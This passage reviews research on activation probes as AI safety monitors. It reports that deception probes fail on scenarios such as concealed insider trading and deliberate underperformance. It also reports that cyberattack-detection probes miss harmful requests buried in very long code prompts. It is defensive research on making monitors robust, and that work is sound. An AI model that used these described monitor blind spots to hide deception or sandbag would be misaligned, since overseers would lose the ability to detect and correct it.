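Safety probes have had mixed results. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. A 99-point loss leaves accuracy near zero, which is much worse than guessing. This could happen if a test set contained only harmful requests and the probe labelled them all harmless. In that case, a different threshold might recover some of the loss.

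A classifier's performance under shift depends more on the type of shift than on its score on familiar data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five kinds of probe to detect deception, and three reached an AUC of 1.000 on data like the training set. The training set pairs identical answers with different instructions, which make the answer honest in one case and deceptive in the other. On a new dataset with the same structure, four of the five probes scored above 0.95. On role-playing scenarios, where the deception is in the answer itself, the best probe scored 0.706. A probe trained on identical answers may have learned to detect traces of an instruction to deceive.

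Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the cause of such losses. They trained probes on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They also reduced the activations to 100 *principal components*, the directions in which the training activations vary most, and trained probes on selected components only. The table gives the AUC on the two harder datasets.

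| Probe | Reports that conceal insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The activations contain enough information to detect both kinds of deception, but the ordinary probe relies on the wrong directions. This failure is closer to the one on Waterbirds, where retraining the last layer was enough, than to the one on the tumour slides, where the features were the larger problem.

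The third row requires target labels, so it shows only that good components exist. The second row is a domain generalization method. A language model read the training examples at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast and rated how well it would carry over to other situations. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components with the highest rating. This closed 78% of the gap to the third row on the insider-trading reports but only 25% on deliberate underperformance. They tested the method with only one model and one source dataset.

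### Long prompts

Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how probes trained only on shorter inputs performed on long prompts that were mostly computer code, with a harmful request somewhere in them. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads.

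| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

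Averaging explains the result in the first row. A 100-token request is only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the mean. An *attention probe* gives some tokens more weight than others, but the remaining tokens still dilute the signal. The version in the fourth row scores every ten-token window and keeps the highest score, so prompt length matters much less.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times the resources. The other solution worked because Kramár and colleagues knew what would change, just as random colour changes helped with tumour slides because stains were known to vary. It helped less with conversations that become harmful over several turns. The window-based probe missed 26% of these and the averaging probe missed 63%, even though both were trained on such conversations.

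### A few labels from the place of use

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report better results under shift. They trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o to recognize situations where a mistake could cause serious harm, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and messages about mental health. The average AUC was above 0.91. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, which largely rules out concept shift. The problem would be harder for a company that defines "high-stakes" differently.

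A probe with a high AUC can still be unsuitable for use on its own. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, it would catch 43 and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model.

Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the deployment setting improved the probes. With enough of these labels, the probes beat the best language model that McKenzie and colleagues prompted for the same task. Starting from the synthetic data still helped with 256 of these labels. This fits the theory of learning from source and target data together, in which source data stop being useful only once target labels are plentiful.

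Neither McKenzie and colleagues nor Yoo and Skapars tried to adapt their probes with unlabelled conversations, which any company running a chatbot has plenty of. Feature alignment would be a risky way to do this, because it does harm when class frequencies differ. Half of McKenzie and colleagues' test examples are high-stakes, but in ordinary use the share might be one in a thousand.
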